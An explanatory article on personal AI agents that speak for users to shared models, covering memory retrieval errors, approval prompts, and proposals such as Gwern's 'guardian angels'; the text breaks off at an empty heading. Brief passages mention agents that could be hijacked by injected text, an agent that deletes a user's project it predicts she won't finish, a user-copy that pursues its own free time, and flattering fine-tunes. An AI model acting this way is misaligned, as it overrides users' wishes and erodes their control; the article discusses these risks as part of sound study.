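# Personal AI agents between users and shared AI models: fidelity to user intent

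## What is a personal agent, and what does it stand between?

A personal AI agent is an AI system that keeps information about one person and acts or speaks for them. It might sort their email, book their travel, negotiate a bill or put their questions to other AI systems. It draws on a profile, which is a stored record of their preferences, their past instructions and facts about their life.

Definitions of a personal agent differ in how much they require. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it by persistence, meaning that its behaviour depends both on the current instruction and on memories, settings and records of past work that survive from one session to the next. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) requires more. Its agent represents the user's goals, values and constraints across tasks and over time, keeps the user's commitments while she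 is away, and recognises when it needs her permission. Products on sale in late 2026 meet the persistence requirement, but the broader definition is still a research agenda, and *Avatar Intelligence* presents it as one.

A personal agent stands between its user and a shared model, which is an AI model that many people use or give input to. Mediation means carrying the user's wishes to the model and bringing its answers back. Fidelity is how closely the agent's words and actions match what its user intends.

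"Shared model" can mean two things. A general model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, serves everybody but answers each person separately. A pooling system combines many people's views into one output that everybody gets, such as a consensus statement. A pooling system may well use a general model to do the summarising, so the two differ in their inputs and outputs.

Ana is a hypothetical resident of a town that is considering closing Mill Street to cars. Her agent sends her questions about the closure to a general model. It also represents her in the town's consultation, where a pooling system condenses residents' views into one statement for the council. If the agent garbles a question, Ana gets a poor answer and can ask again. But if it misstates her view in the consultation, the error goes into a statement made on behalf of the whole town. She may never find out, because she couldn't identify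 her own contribution in a summary of several thousand opinions.

### The machinery

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and computes which pieces of text are likely to come next. It writes an answer by adding one piece at a time. The context window is the limit on how much text the model can take into account at once. Text outside this window doesn't affect the answer unless the model learned it in training. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning changes these weights through further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

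A developer who wants a model to suit Ana can put text about her in every prompt or fine-tune a copy of the model on her writing and choices. The text takes little effort to add, and Ana can read it and delete a line. Changes to the weights are harder to inspect and undo.

OpenClaw, a free open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, keeps information about the user and its own instructions in text files, and copies their contents into the prompt at the start of a session. *Agent runtime*, a page of its documentation, lists these files. One holds the user's profile and how she likes the agent to address her, and others hold the agent's persona and limits, its operating instructions and its long-term memory. OpenClaw cuts long files short and marks the cut, so the agent may not see the end of a long profile unless it opens the full file.

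A profile that has grown for years won't fit into a prompt anyway, so agents search it. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual method. An embedding model turns the user's request and each stored memory into vectors, long lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The agent then scores each memory by the cosine of the angle between its vector *v* and the request's vector *q*:

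S(q, v) = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. The *k* memories with the highest scores go into the prompt ahead of the request. But the score only measures how alike two texts are. Zhang and colleagues use a separate yes-or-no quantity, A(m, x), for whether a memory *m* should bear on a request *x* at all, and ordinary similarity search never computes it. They define a failure as a memory that ranks among the top *k* although A = 0.

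The remaining piece is tool use, in which the model writes a request in a fixed format, the surrounding program carries it out, and the result is added to the context window. xAI, which develops the Grok models, defines tools as what let an agent get information and take action through other software, a command line, or a computer's screen and keyboard. A tool can also be another AI model, which is how Ana's agent can send her question to one.

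### One model on both sides

Ana's agent and the shared model often have the same model inside. In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, the reporter set up the agent by choosing a name, a personality and a "vibe", then picked Claude, Anthropic's general model, to run it. ChatGPT was another option.

The commercial products seem to be built in much the same way. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each user of Muse, Meta's personal agent, gets a dedicated cloud computer that no one else's agent can reach. Muse runs on a model called Muse Spark, which Fortune (2026) reports also powers Meta's general assistant and is available to outside developers. OpenAI's agents, called dots, run on GPT-6 Astra, which also powers the "Pro" reasoning option in ordinary ChatGPT, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) show. Customers of Grok Bot, xAI's agent, can't pick the model; xAI lets Cursor,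 the company whose accounts the product uses, choose it. Large customers can list permitted models, with a warning that the bot might not follow the list.

None of these makers describes training a separate model for each user, so "personal" seems to refer to the profile, the instructions and sometimes the computer, while all users share the same weights. If Ana's agent and the general model it consults are the same model, any gap or bias in that model is likely to affect both, and the agent is badly placed to catch it. Whoever trains the shared model also influences how her agent interprets her, however carefully she edits her profile. An agent fine-tuned on Ana would be more personal, though it too would start from shared weights.

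### One request, step by step

Ana likes the idea of closing Mill Street because children walk to school along it. But her father has bad hips, and a neighbour drives him to her door every Thursday. She types, "Find out if closing Mill Street would be a problem for Dad."

1. Ana forms a wish. She wants to know whether the neighbour could still drop her father at the door. Her message leaves out the neighbour, the car and the hips, because she knows all that. So some of the meaning is gone before the agent has done anything. Part of it may not exist yet, since she has never asked herself whether a walk of a hundred metres would be acceptable.

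2. The agent interprets the request. It searches the profile and finds "father has arthritis in both hips", which helps, and "Ana cycles to work and hates the traffic", which is close in topic and has no bearing on her father. Either can steer the reading. Zhang and colleagues tested agents on benchmarks that target this kind of error, where a stored trait such as impatience leaks into the settings of an unrelated and sometimes safety-critical task. The average failure rate was 5.1 percent without memory and over 50 percent with it. Some of this is fixable. A small filter that judges whether a memory suits the task cut leakage between unrelated parts of a user's life from 27.0 to 3.5 percent, in OpenClaw running on the older model GPT-4o mini.

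3. The agent words a message. It asks the general model: "How do street closures affect older residents with limited mobility?" That is a sensible question, and it keeps her father's details private, but the Thursday drop-off has vanished from it. Distortion is the name for such a change between what the user intends and what the shared model receives. By this point it has had three chances to build up.

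4. The shared model answers. It replies to the message it got, explaining that many towns let permit holders drive into closed streets and that the rules and hours vary. It may also make mistakes of its own, or know nothing about Mill Street. Nothing in a fluent answer reveals that Ana had a different question.

5. The agent selects and reports. Her profile records that she likes short answers, so the agent writes: "Probably fine. Towns usually let disabled people drive in." Choosing what reaches the user is filtering, and here it has removed the permit. Her father doesn't have one, and he isn't the driver.

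6. Ana corrects. She can correct only what she sees, which is one line. If she happens to know about permits she writes back, and her correction then passes through the same interpretation, wording and selection as the original request. If she doesn't, she goes into the consultation thinking the matter is settled.

An agent's oversight burden is the time and attention its user spends on instructing, answering, checking and correcting it. Wu and colleagues include this burden in a score, U − λP. U is the value the agent delivers after its running costs, P is the human effort of supervising it divided by the effort of doing the task without an agent, and λ is the weight one chooses to give that effort. An agent with P above 1 makes more work for its user than it saves. Wu and colleagues offer the formula as a framework and report no measurements with it, but it helps explain why having the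 user check everything is not a solution. If Ana had to read every message in both directions, she might as well ask the general model herself.

In the consultation, the sequence is slightly different. Suppose Ana tells her agent that she supports the closure as long as cars can still drop people at their doors, and the agent enters "supports the closure", omitting the condition, which was the part she cared about. She then receives a statement about the whole town, which the council may also have by the time she reads it.

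### Where current products return decisions to the user

The products of late 2026 mostly place the user's check between steps three and four, just before something leaves the agent. Meta describes Muse as filling in forms, negotiating, and continuing to work after its user closes the app. It asks her before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something, and a second agent, which Meta calls the Sentinel, must clear everything that goes out to the internet. Dots also keep working between conversations, on jobs from travel arrangements to debugging computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. The user defines what a dot may do on its own, and OpenAI has it bring results back for her review. xAI's *Grok Bot* describes named bots with lasting memory and a cloud computer, which can learn a routine by following along once.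 According to xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, most of their actions run without asking, but an automated reviewer shows an approval card when it finds a reason to or when an action matches one of the user's "Ask first" rules. Outgoing messages wait as drafts by default, though xAI's *Message and collaborate* explains how to turn drafts off. OpenClaw leaves the most to its user. Under its *Exec approvals*, the agent can run a command on her machine when the policy, a list of permitted commands, and any approval she requires all allow it. The settings range from blocking every command to running every command without a prompt, and an earlier version of the documentation gave running without a prompt as the default.

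Wu and colleagues see these products as partway between two stages. In the earlier stage, the user still steers the key decisions. In the later stage, the agent makes routine decisions itself and people step in at a few checkpoints.

The makers' examples of checkpoints concern acts with outside effects: sending, publishing, buying, deleting and changing permissions. They don't include choosing which memories to use, phrasing a question to another model or leaving something out of a report. Ana would probably see a card before her agent emailed the council, but not before it told her that her father would be fine. She could check what the agent had done, since Muse keeps a full record of its actions and Grok Bot shows its activity in the conversation, but she would need some reason to suspect a problem.

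Users may not pay much attention even to the prompts that do appear. Techlicious, a consumer-technology site, cites Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of permission prompts, and Anthropic itself uses the term "approval fatigue". A click on "approve" is therefore weak evidence that the user compared the agent's wording with what she had in mind, though the figure doesn't prove carelessness, because most of those requests may have been right to approve.

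## Who proposes personal agents, and why?

Companies sell personal agents mostly as a way to get chores done. Academics, campaigners and essayists also argue for them, mostly for reasons other than saving time. Some want agents to protect users from the companies that run the shared models. Others think people will soon be too slow to supervise the AI systems acting around them, or already have too little time to take part in public decisions. These concerns lead to quite different designs, and an agent that addresses one may do nothing about the others.

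### Agents the user controls

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) starts with platforms, the companies that stand between people and what they are looking for, such as Google in search, Amazon in shopping and Meta in communication. Unlike a lawyer, who acts for one side, a platform deals with both sides, takes a cut and decides what they can do through it. eBay, for example, detects and forbids attempts to swap contact details.

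Kapoor and colleagues expect these companies, and newer ones with the same ambitions, to run most personal agents by default, and they call such agents "platform agents". Targeted advertising today relies on statistical guesses about billions of people and seldom works on any one of them. An agent that had read someone's email and handled their shopping for years would know them about as well as a close friend does, and the company running it could use that knowledge to steer them. Switching to a rival's agent would be hard because it would start with no knowledge of them.

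Kapoor and colleagues' alternative is the "agent advocate", which acts only for its user and runs on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could merge the feeds of several social networks, or hold a group chat together across rival messaging services. It could also read an article, decide whether it is worth paying a few cents for, and provably forget it if not, so that the publisher loses nothing. They are less specific about when an advocate should check with its user. Their safeguards mainly limit which agents it may deal with. For example, a user could restrict it to agents with recognised credentials, or to agents no more capable than itself.

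They think none of this will happen unaided, so they ask for public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns, open technical standards, and competition rules that stop platforms from shutting out other people's agents. They concede that nobody has solved the problem of making an agent loyal, that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed, and that a company building advocates will have the same profit motive as any other. Their fallback claim, which is more modest than their title and easier to defend, is that platform agents and advocates are two ends of a continuum and any movement towards advocates helps.

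Doc Searls, an internet pioneer who co-founded the nonprofit Customer Commons, distinguishes personal from personalised AI by who owns it. He describes what OpenAI and Google offer as "a personalized service—from them" (quoted in Downes, 2024, *Personal vs. Personalized AI*). Personal AI would be something the user owns and controls. Meta's Muse gives each user a dedicated computer, but by this test it is personalised because Meta owns the computer.

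Searls's design is a "personal operating system", a layer of software on the user's machine to which the user adds abilities, starting with memory. The most concrete ability reverses the cookie notice. The user's agent would offer her privacy terms to a company's agent, which could accept or refuse them, according to ProjectVRM, Searls's blog on relations between customers and companies. In this scheme, known as MyTerms, the user chooses the terms from a list that a nonprofit publishes, and ProjectVRM adds that both sides keep identical records of the outcome. The agent needs hardly any judgement for this, but for weightier acts, such as moving money or sharing health data, Searls asks for delegated authority, audit trails and remedies. Kling (2026) quotes the passage in *AI Links, 6/26/2026*.

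Full ownership is a long way off. ProjectVRM gives the example of Peter Kaminski, who has worked every day since the spring of 2026 with a small team of agents that keep their memories and files on his own machine, but the models they use still run in the cloud. Searls (2026), in *AI Is the World's Largest Magic 8 Ball*, writes that personal AI is as hard to imagine now as personal computing was in 1976. Searls considers it inevitable but doesn't expect to live to see it. Searls has a stake in personal AI as a volunteer officer of Kwaai, the group building the operating system.

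On forums about AI safety, advocates of open-source agents have asked for something broader: one agent, securely paired with one person, that gives advice on everything from health to friendship and acts as that person's proxy with other systems. They model this agent on good parents and trusted friends, so it would look after its user's wellbeing and balance her interests against other people's. They doubt that the big vendors will build agents to represent someone in a political assembly, because doing so would bring controversy and no revenue. They also warn fellow advocates that an agent whose only advantage was privacy would probably fail to catch on. Self-hosted email and calendars have failed to do so in about twenty years because they offered users little beyond the satisfaction of acting on principle.

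Ahn (2026) makes a different case in *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Ahn worries about uniformity. If every investment firm relied on the same "best" model, one flawed assumption in it could send them all into the same trades and destabilise the whole market. Firms whose systems had learned from different data, with different tolerances for risk, would make more varied trades. Ahn expects companies to keep training the core models centrally, while personalisation happens on people's own devices.

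That arrangement protects against less than Ahn hopes. Firms with different risk tolerances will trade differently even on the same forecast, which creates some diversity. But a flaw in the shared core could still affect all the firms, as it could the agents of Ana and her neighbours, however different their profiles.

### Agents for decisions people can't attend to

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that studies how well AI systems represent people, expects everyone to have large teams of agents working for them. It worries that a small misreading of the user's instruction can grow each time one agent passes work to another, and that feedback from the user at the end comes too late to help. Suppose, for illustration, that each handoff has a 99 percent chance of keeping the instruction intact and nobody repairs the errors. The chance that the instruction survives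 a hundred handoffs is then 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent.

The organisation proposes a "representative agent" that continually judges whether the working agents are serving the user. It would model her preferences (what she likes in the near term), her goals (what she is trying to achieve in a given context) and her values (the principles she wants respected). On Mill Street, Ana might prefer a quiet road, have the goal of a safe walk to school, and hold the value that nobody should be cut off from their family. A judge that modelled only her preferences and goals would approve a message that left out her condition about drop-offs.

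The same agent could speak for her in public decisions. The Collective Intelligence Project imagines a state that plans to phase out petrol vehicles. Each citizen's agent would receive a forecast of how the change would affect that household's finances and air quality, and legislators would learn under what conditions people would accept it. The agent should consult its user when a decision is ambiguous or the stakes are high, but the organisation lists recognising these moments as an unsolved problem.

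It also proposes a standard for trusting the agent, the "Volitional Turing Test". In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Here the user is the judge, and the agent passes if she can't distinguish its decisions from those she would have made herself. One way to run the test would be to mix Ana's past decisions with the agent's and ask her to pick out hers. The agent would pass if she did no better than chance.

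On a question where Ana is torn, she might recognise herself in either answer, so an agent could pass the test while choosing the opposite of what she would have chosen on the day. The organisation's current work also differs from the test. The organisation gives a language model a demographic profile and a question, then compares the model's prediction with answers from its surveys of thousands of people across 70 countries. A model could do very well at this without any information about Ana's father.

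AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, applies the idea to elections. Elected representatives rely on coarse signals of what voters want, such as polls and a vote every few years. Ballot measures are yes or no, so a popular idea can fail because of its wording and not be voted on again for years. An agent that knew someone's politics could first advise them on candidates and measures. Later, and far more speculatively, it could vote on their behalf. The most extreme version is a legislature in which millions of such agents debate and vote on laws.

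The proxy would act alone where its user's record made her position clear, ask her when it wasn't confident, and leave the issues she cared about most to her. It could also guess her answer to a new question and check the guess with her, which would show both of them how often it needed to ask. This all depends on the proxy being unsure when it might be wrong. Ana's profile records that she cycles to work and hates the traffic, so the proxy would be confident of her position on Mill Street and wouldn't ask. The AI Frontiers excerpt also raises the concern that people, who form political views partly by arguing about them, might lose the habit if proxies did the arguing.

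### Copying the user

Wu and colleagues want personal agents to have more than a profile of the user's preferences. They want a model of how the user reasons and which trade-offs she will accept, and they want it to stay consistent across different kinds of tasks. Their roadmap sorts such agents into four levels by how much the user delegates, with today's products between L1 and L2.

- L0, "human-for-the-loop": the agent automates fragments of a task, and the user remains involved in both the work and the decisions.
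- L1, "human-in-the-loop": the agent carries out longer pieces of work, and the user steers and checks.
- L2, "human-on-the-loop": the agent takes over routine decisions too, subject to a few checkpoints.
- L3, "human-out-of-the-loop": the agent handles everything within an area the user has delegated, and people audit the results afterwards, settle disputes and update its policy.

The levels apply to areas of life, so Ana could put her dentist's appointments at L3 and keep the consultation at L1. One of Wu and colleagues' examples shows where an agent might stop acting alone. A work trip clashes with a parent–teacher meeting that the user promised weeks ago to attend. The agent looks for a later departure by itself, but if neither engagement can move, it brings the conflict to her. In another example, a project manager's agent may postpone an internal launch and tell the affected teams,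 but it can't change a promise the sales department made to a customer, because the manager has no authority over that promise.

Users can revise their goals and withdraw authority at every level. At L3 this control is limited, because withdrawing authority prevents further actions but doesn't undo those the agent has already taken. If Ana dismisses her agent after the town has pooled her view with everyone else's, the statement will stay as it is. Wu and colleagues propose insurance for losses that the technical controls fail to prevent, and acknowledge that money can't undo every harm.

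*Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) proposes the most complete copy. Gwern Branwen is an independent essayist who has experimented with language models for years. The idea came partly from trying to phone his great-aunt and finding her voicemail full day after day. She kept it full on purpose because there were too many phone scams and she no longer trusted herself to deal with them. Her daughter now screened everything. Gwern asked himself why he expected to cope any better with scams in a few years' time.

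His other worry is becoming useless. If a person has to check everything an AI system does, the person sets the pace. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up S when a machine does a share *p* of a job *s* times faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

S can't exceed 1/(1 − p), however large *s* becomes. Someone who must still do a tenth of the job can gain at most tenfold, and a hundredfold gain requires them to do no more than 1 percent of it. Gwern wants a hundredfold gain. He writes less than one good piece a month, so he would have to produce about three a day, with about 160 minutes to read, criticise and correct each.

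Gwern doesn't think today's chatbots can serve as guardian angels, because companies train them to play the same assistant character for everyone. That character knows little about the person it is helping, and anyone who can slip text into its prompt may be able to redirect it. A guardian angel would not have this character. Its developer would keep training a model on one person's writing, choices and answers until the model could predict what that person would say.

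In economics, the principal–agent problem arises when someone who acts for another person (the principal) has interests of their own. Gwern claims that a copy of the user "weakly solves" this problem because it shares the user's values. He also speculates that a copy would be harder to hijack, since it would read a suspicious instruction much as the user reads a phishing email. He would have it screen the user's messages.

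Gwern aims for the angel to be more than 99 percent autonomous, with the user deciding what is worth doing and answering a few hard questions a day. He regards an agent that never asks questions as badly calibrated or worse. He would delegate politics in the same way, with the angel taking part in every vote and debate and consulting its user only when uncertain.

Gwern and Searls disagree about hardware. Gwern calls local models a dangerous temptation, since most people don't want to run servers. He expects angels to run on tamper-proof cloud machines behind encrypted connections, at more than $1,000 a month in mid-2026, and says nobody offers one yet. That summer he was exploring a prototype based on about a gigabyte of his own text, and he would count it as promising if it could turn a one-sentence topic into an essay he would publish. Few people have an archive like his, and *Screencasts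 could be scalable data evals for single user*, a response to his essay, suggests using recorded browsing sessions to test a model of someone who has published little.

The proposals differ most in who runs the agent and in whether it copies its user:

| Proposal | Who runs the agent | Copy or adviser? | What it mediates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | The user, or a small company working for her | Neither in particular; a representative that acts only for her | Shopping, media, messaging and other dealings with platforms |
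| Searls | The user, on a machine she owns | An extension of her memory and abilities | Her own records, and her terms with companies |
| Open-source advocates on AI forums | The user, with open-source software | Adviser, caretaker and proxy | Nearly all of life, including politics |
| Ahn | Companies train the core; the user's device personalises it | A partner tuned to her habits | Everyday tasks and professional decisions |
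| Collective Intelligence Project | Left open | A model of her that judges other agents | Teams of agents, and public decisions |
| AI Frontiers | Left open | Adviser first, possibly a voting proxy later | Elections, ballot measures and lawmaking |
| Wu and colleagues | Left open; the user can withdraw its authority | A model of how she decides | Work, money, daily life and other people's agents |
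| Gwern | A specialised company, on secure cloud servers | Copy | Nearly everything, including incoming messages |

### The dispute over Guardian Angels

Gwern uses the term "digital twin", as do companies that sell personalised models as replicas of a person's identity and values. Engineers coined the term for models that precisely mirror a physical system such as a machine, and *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* questions whether it suits a model of a person. Readers of Gwern's essay also questioned whether even an excellent twin would be good to have.

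Gwern writes that the angel is its user's ally "by definition". A commenter on the AI and reasoning forum LessWrong replied that copying someone's values doesn't reliably produce a friend of that person. Many values refer to their owner. If Ana wants more free time and her copy inherits that wish unchanged, the copy wants free time for itself. A reader in the Hacker News thread on *Guardian Angels* made the same point with a joke about a twin that decides its user is an inefficient version of itself who uses too many of its tokens.

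Gwern's essay contains part of an answer. In it, the user defines what counts as success, and the angel asks her whenever it is unsure. An agent built that way aims at what Ana would approve of, so it acts on her wish for free time by trying to free up Ana's time rather than its own. But then the agent keeps serving her wishes because it asks her questions, not because it copies her, and an ordinary assistant can ask questions too.

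The same commenter objected to Gwern's promise that the angel would produce what its user produces, "but with higher quality", arguing that anyone who could make a model of a human being smarter while keeping it loyal to the original and its values uncorrupted would have solved most of the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Gwern does say that angels can't solve alignment in general. He thinks they don't have to, because their values only need to drift slowly enough to stay tolerable over one lifetime, and the user can correct them along the way. Some of the extra quality could also come from more revision, such as ten rounds where the user would have done two. That seems right for essays, but it is less reassuring for an agent that negotiates or votes, because the user may be unable to tell a better decision from a merely different one.

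In the LessWrong discussion of *Guardian Angels*, the strongest practical objection was that personal models will lag behind the frontier. Home computers can't run the best open models, which are themselves weaker than the best closed ones, and renting a server gives attackers a new target. A personal model would have to defend its user against something considerably smarter. One commenter suggested secure hardware and encrypted training in the cloud, and hoped that competition would push providers to improve. Gwern's design also keeps a complete log of the user's data, so a developer can retrain a newer model on it at any time. But Gwern himself estimates that open models have historically lagged by six to twelve months, which hardly matters for drafting an essay but could matter a great deal against an attacker who has the newest model.

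Another commenter in the thread had tried to fine-tune models to match their own behaviour and reported that the results were always extremely biased and flattering. This is one person's experience, without measurements, but the commenter also gave a good example. In it, an agent predicts that its user will never finish a project and deletes it to free up space. The prediction may well be correct, but the user still wanted to keep the project, and predicting what she will do doesn't give the agent permission to do it for her.

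Other readers doubted that a copy would resist hijacking, since an attacker could pose as a source of information about the user's personality. Several asked which conflicting desires the angel should serve when, for instance, its user is addicted to betting. The replies suggested letting users customise their angels or having providers set firm limits, but said this wouldn't settle the matter.

### One shared character, configured for each user

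The alternative to personal agents is to focus on the shared model. Developers give it a single assistant character, study that character closely, and adapt it to each person with a profile and a set of permissions. Current products already work much like this, and the case for this approach is strong.

Personal agents run on the shared model's weights, so that model has to be aligned with or without them. If that succeeds, an assistant that reads Ana's profile may serve her well enough that a separate agent modeled on her would add little.

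A single character is also easier to test, and when researchers find a flaw in it, they can fix it for everyone. Gwern accepts that the only meaningful test of a guardian angel is a long-running one judged solely by its user. A million users would therefore need a million separate evaluations, nearly all by amateurs. Training a model separately for each person can also cause harm. Gwern notes that fine-tuning only on helpfulness data may cause "emergent misalignment", in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

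A shared model can also protect people other than its user, because the company that trains it can at least try to make it refuse to help scammers. Gwern wants the angel to be free of any outside influence on its user's values, including the written principles that some companies train into their models. On Hacker News, one reader answered "Definitely!" when another asked whether a successful scammer could have an angel too.

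Convenience is another argument against personal agents. Kapoor and colleagues grant that platform companies have more data, computing power and engineering talent, along with established security practices, and that hundreds of millions of people already choose their chatbots over the alternatives. For a public consultation, it would be even simpler to ask people directly and improve the system that pools their answers. AI Frontiers' excerpt mentions research on "generative social choice", in which AI systems learn individuals' policy preferences and draft proposals that a large majority would accept. Ana could type two sentences about Mill Street herself, so no agent could drop her condition.

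Gwern replies that a model aligned to many people may suit none of them. Companies train chatbots on ratings from large numbers of people, and he thinks this produces a bland average. He cites a well-known training study in which people disagreed up to 35 percent of the time about simple summaries. The researchers took this as a reason to use a language model instead of human raters. A profile can account for some of these differences, such as whether Ana likes short answers. It helps less when people disagree about what is right, since the developer must still decide which of their views the assistant will act on.

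Better testing also doesn't change who controls the assistant, because a company that can configure it for Ana can reconfigure it for an advertiser. A small company, or Ana herself, could avoid this without building a copy of her by running a well-studied assistant character on an open model. That would give Kapoor and colleagues most of what they ask for without the risks of a twin. The model would be weaker than the best closed ones, and someone would have to pay for the server. The assistant would also need to learn about the Thursday drop-off, which Ana has never thought to mention.

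## How does the agent learn what its user wants?

Ana's agent could learn about the Thursday drop-off in several ways. She may have mentioned it in an old message that the agent saved, or she might bring it up if the agent interviewed her about her family. A model trained on years of her emails might have picked up the pattern. Or the agent could ask how her father gets to her house. Developers use or propose all four methods, and a good agent would probably combine them. They differ in how much of her time they take and in what they miss.

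### A written profile

The simplest method is to write things down. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaAgent*, describe a fairly complete version, which runs in a loop:

1. The agent stores each exchange, with its time and setting and what the user actually answered or chose.
2. A language model summarises these exchanges into a short profile of lasting traits and preferences.
3. When a request arrives, the agent retrieves the stored exchanges most similar to it and uses them alongside the profile.
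4. Every so often the agent replays recent requests, compares its own answers with the user's, writes a criticism of the difference, and revises its instructions about the user.

In one test, the system predicted which paper a particular researcher would cite. The full system was right 91.9 percent of the time, compared with 77.2 percent for the same model with a plain prompt. Accuracy fell to 82.1 percent without the stored memories, but only to 89.4 percent without the revisions in step 4. Predicting how a given user would tag films was harder. The full system got 51.3 percent right, compared with 38.7 percent for the model with a plain prompt.

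In tasks like these, past choices are a good guide to the next one. A profile captures what the user has said and what she does repeatedly, but it misses whatever never came up. It can also bring in the wrong memory, and Zhang and colleagues measured such leaks in *Beyond Similarity*. Gwern adds that retrieval handles "unknown unknowns" poorly. For example, the agent won't search for the neighbour's car if nothing in the request suggests a car.

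### An interview

An interview can reveal things about a user that never come up in errands. Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had the agents answer a standard social survey as those people would. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that they scored 85 percent, compared with about 70 percent for agents that had only demographic facts. People change some of their answers when they retake the survey two weeks later, so the score is the agent's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. If someone repeats 80 percent of her answers, an agent that scores 85 percent would match about 68 percent of her answers.

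A two-hour interview yields roughly 100 to 150 questions and answers, according to *InterviewSim* (2026), and few people will sit through one often. Interviews also don't bring out everything an agent needs. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) argues that they elicit a person's traits rather than decision policies, meaning how the person would choose in a particular case. An hour-long interview with Ana would probably establish that she is close to her father and dislikes traffic, but it might not establish which matters more to her when the two conflict on Mill Street.

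### Training on the user's data

Fine-tuning stores information about the user in the model's weights. In Gwern's proposal, the model predicts each next piece of the user's writing from what came before, and training then adjusts the weights to make her actual words slightly more likely.

Dynamic evaluation keeps training the model as new text arrives, whereas ordinary fine-tuning stops at the text that already exists. The model predicts Ana's latest message and then trains on it, so each message and correction changes the model she uses next. This was a standard technique in the 2010s for an older kind of language model. Gwern wants to revive it because corrections don't change the weights of today's assistants, so an hour spent correcting them is mostly wasted.

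Training can capture habits that nobody would think to put in a profile, such as how Ana softens a refusal, and it can draw on more text than fits in the context window. But models often use a fact less well when they learned it through fine-tuning than when it is in the prompt. A model that has learned "A is B" may fail when asked about B, and it may overlook the "not" in a sentence. So a model trained on one email saying that Ana's father does not have a permit could learn that he has one, or learn nothing about it. To address this, Gwern proposes having a model write paraphrases, questions and commentary about each text and training on those as well.

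He considers two other problems manageable. Training on new text can erase old abilities, but mixing in a small amount of general text mostly prevents this. Dynamic evaluation takes more than three times as much computing as ordinary use, because adjusting the weights takes about twice as much as making the prediction. He expects falling computing prices to offset this.

The data sets a harder limit on what the agent can learn. Gwern points out that daily life is repetitive, so even a complete log soon stops revealing anything new about a person. Ten years of Ana's emails may never mention how far her father can walk.

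### Choosing the question

Active learning means that the agent picks the questions whose answers would teach it most. Gwern would train several models on the same person's data and have each model predict the person's answer to each candidate question. The agent would ask only the questions on which the models disagree, since the other answers would probably teach it little, and the models would then train on the replies. He already uses a simpler version with ordinary chatbots. The chatbot reads an essay or interview, drafts many questions, writes several answers the person might give to each, and then selects a question to ask.

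An agent can learn what its user wants with far fewer questions if it chooses them well. Suppose it needs to know how far Ana's father can walk, which is somewhere between 0 and 1,000 metres. If it always asks about the middle of the remaining range, each answer halves that range, and ten answers narrow it to about a metre. Ten questions about randomly chosen distances would leave a range of about 170 metres on average. Gwern expects choosing questions well to help similarly with preferences in general, with error falling exponentially instead of with the square root of the amount of data. His related proposal, *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys*, would use long psychological tests to teach models which short sequences of questions are most efficient.

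Halving works when the answers lie along one line and the person answers consistently, but preferences are rarely so orderly. A walk that is fine in May may be too far in January. The evidence from interviews for adaptive questioning is also modest so far. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* cites Wang and colleagues, who found that adaptive questioning did better only when the number of questions was small. It also cites Deng and colleagues, who found no difference between adaptive AI interviews and fixed questionnaires in predicting people's marketing ratings, though the two groups didn't supply equal amounts of information. Wang's result is still encouraging for personal agents, because a busy user will answer only a few questions.

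Disagreement between models is also an imperfect sign of ignorance, because models trained on the same data may all miss the same thing.

### A goal that only the user knows

Gwern describes the relation between an agent and its user as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define this as a game between a human and a robot who both receive the same reward at each step:

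R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act.

The robot always aims to maximise the human's reward. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it makes her coffee and doesn't start wanting coffee itself. This answers the objection that a copy of Ana would want free time for itself.

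In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot infers a person's goal by assuming she acts as if she were alone. In CIRL, she has a reason to teach the robot through her actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. Acting alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot with no prior information about her preferences would infer that she probably much prefers paperclips and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she has little preference and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. She loses 0.02 on her own turn but raises the total by about 4. Similarly, Ana gives her agent useful information if she takes a few extra seconds to type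 "he can't walk far".

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, note that computing the best strategy for such games is intractable in general, but they identify a class of games in which a suitably informative first move is enough to reveal the goal. *AssistanceZero* (2025) tested the approach in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build a house without having seen the plan. A popular learning algorithm built houses easily when it knew the plan but struggled to help when it didn't.

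The theory also assumes that θ exists and that the human knows it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. If some of her values have no common scale, there may be no true θ to find. Even on a simple question such as whether a hundred-metre walk is acceptable, Ana may work out her answer only when asked.

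Gwern finds the setting forgiving because the user corrects every mistake, so the agent need not make it again. But Ana can correct only the mistakes she sees, such as a badly worded email.

### When the user changes

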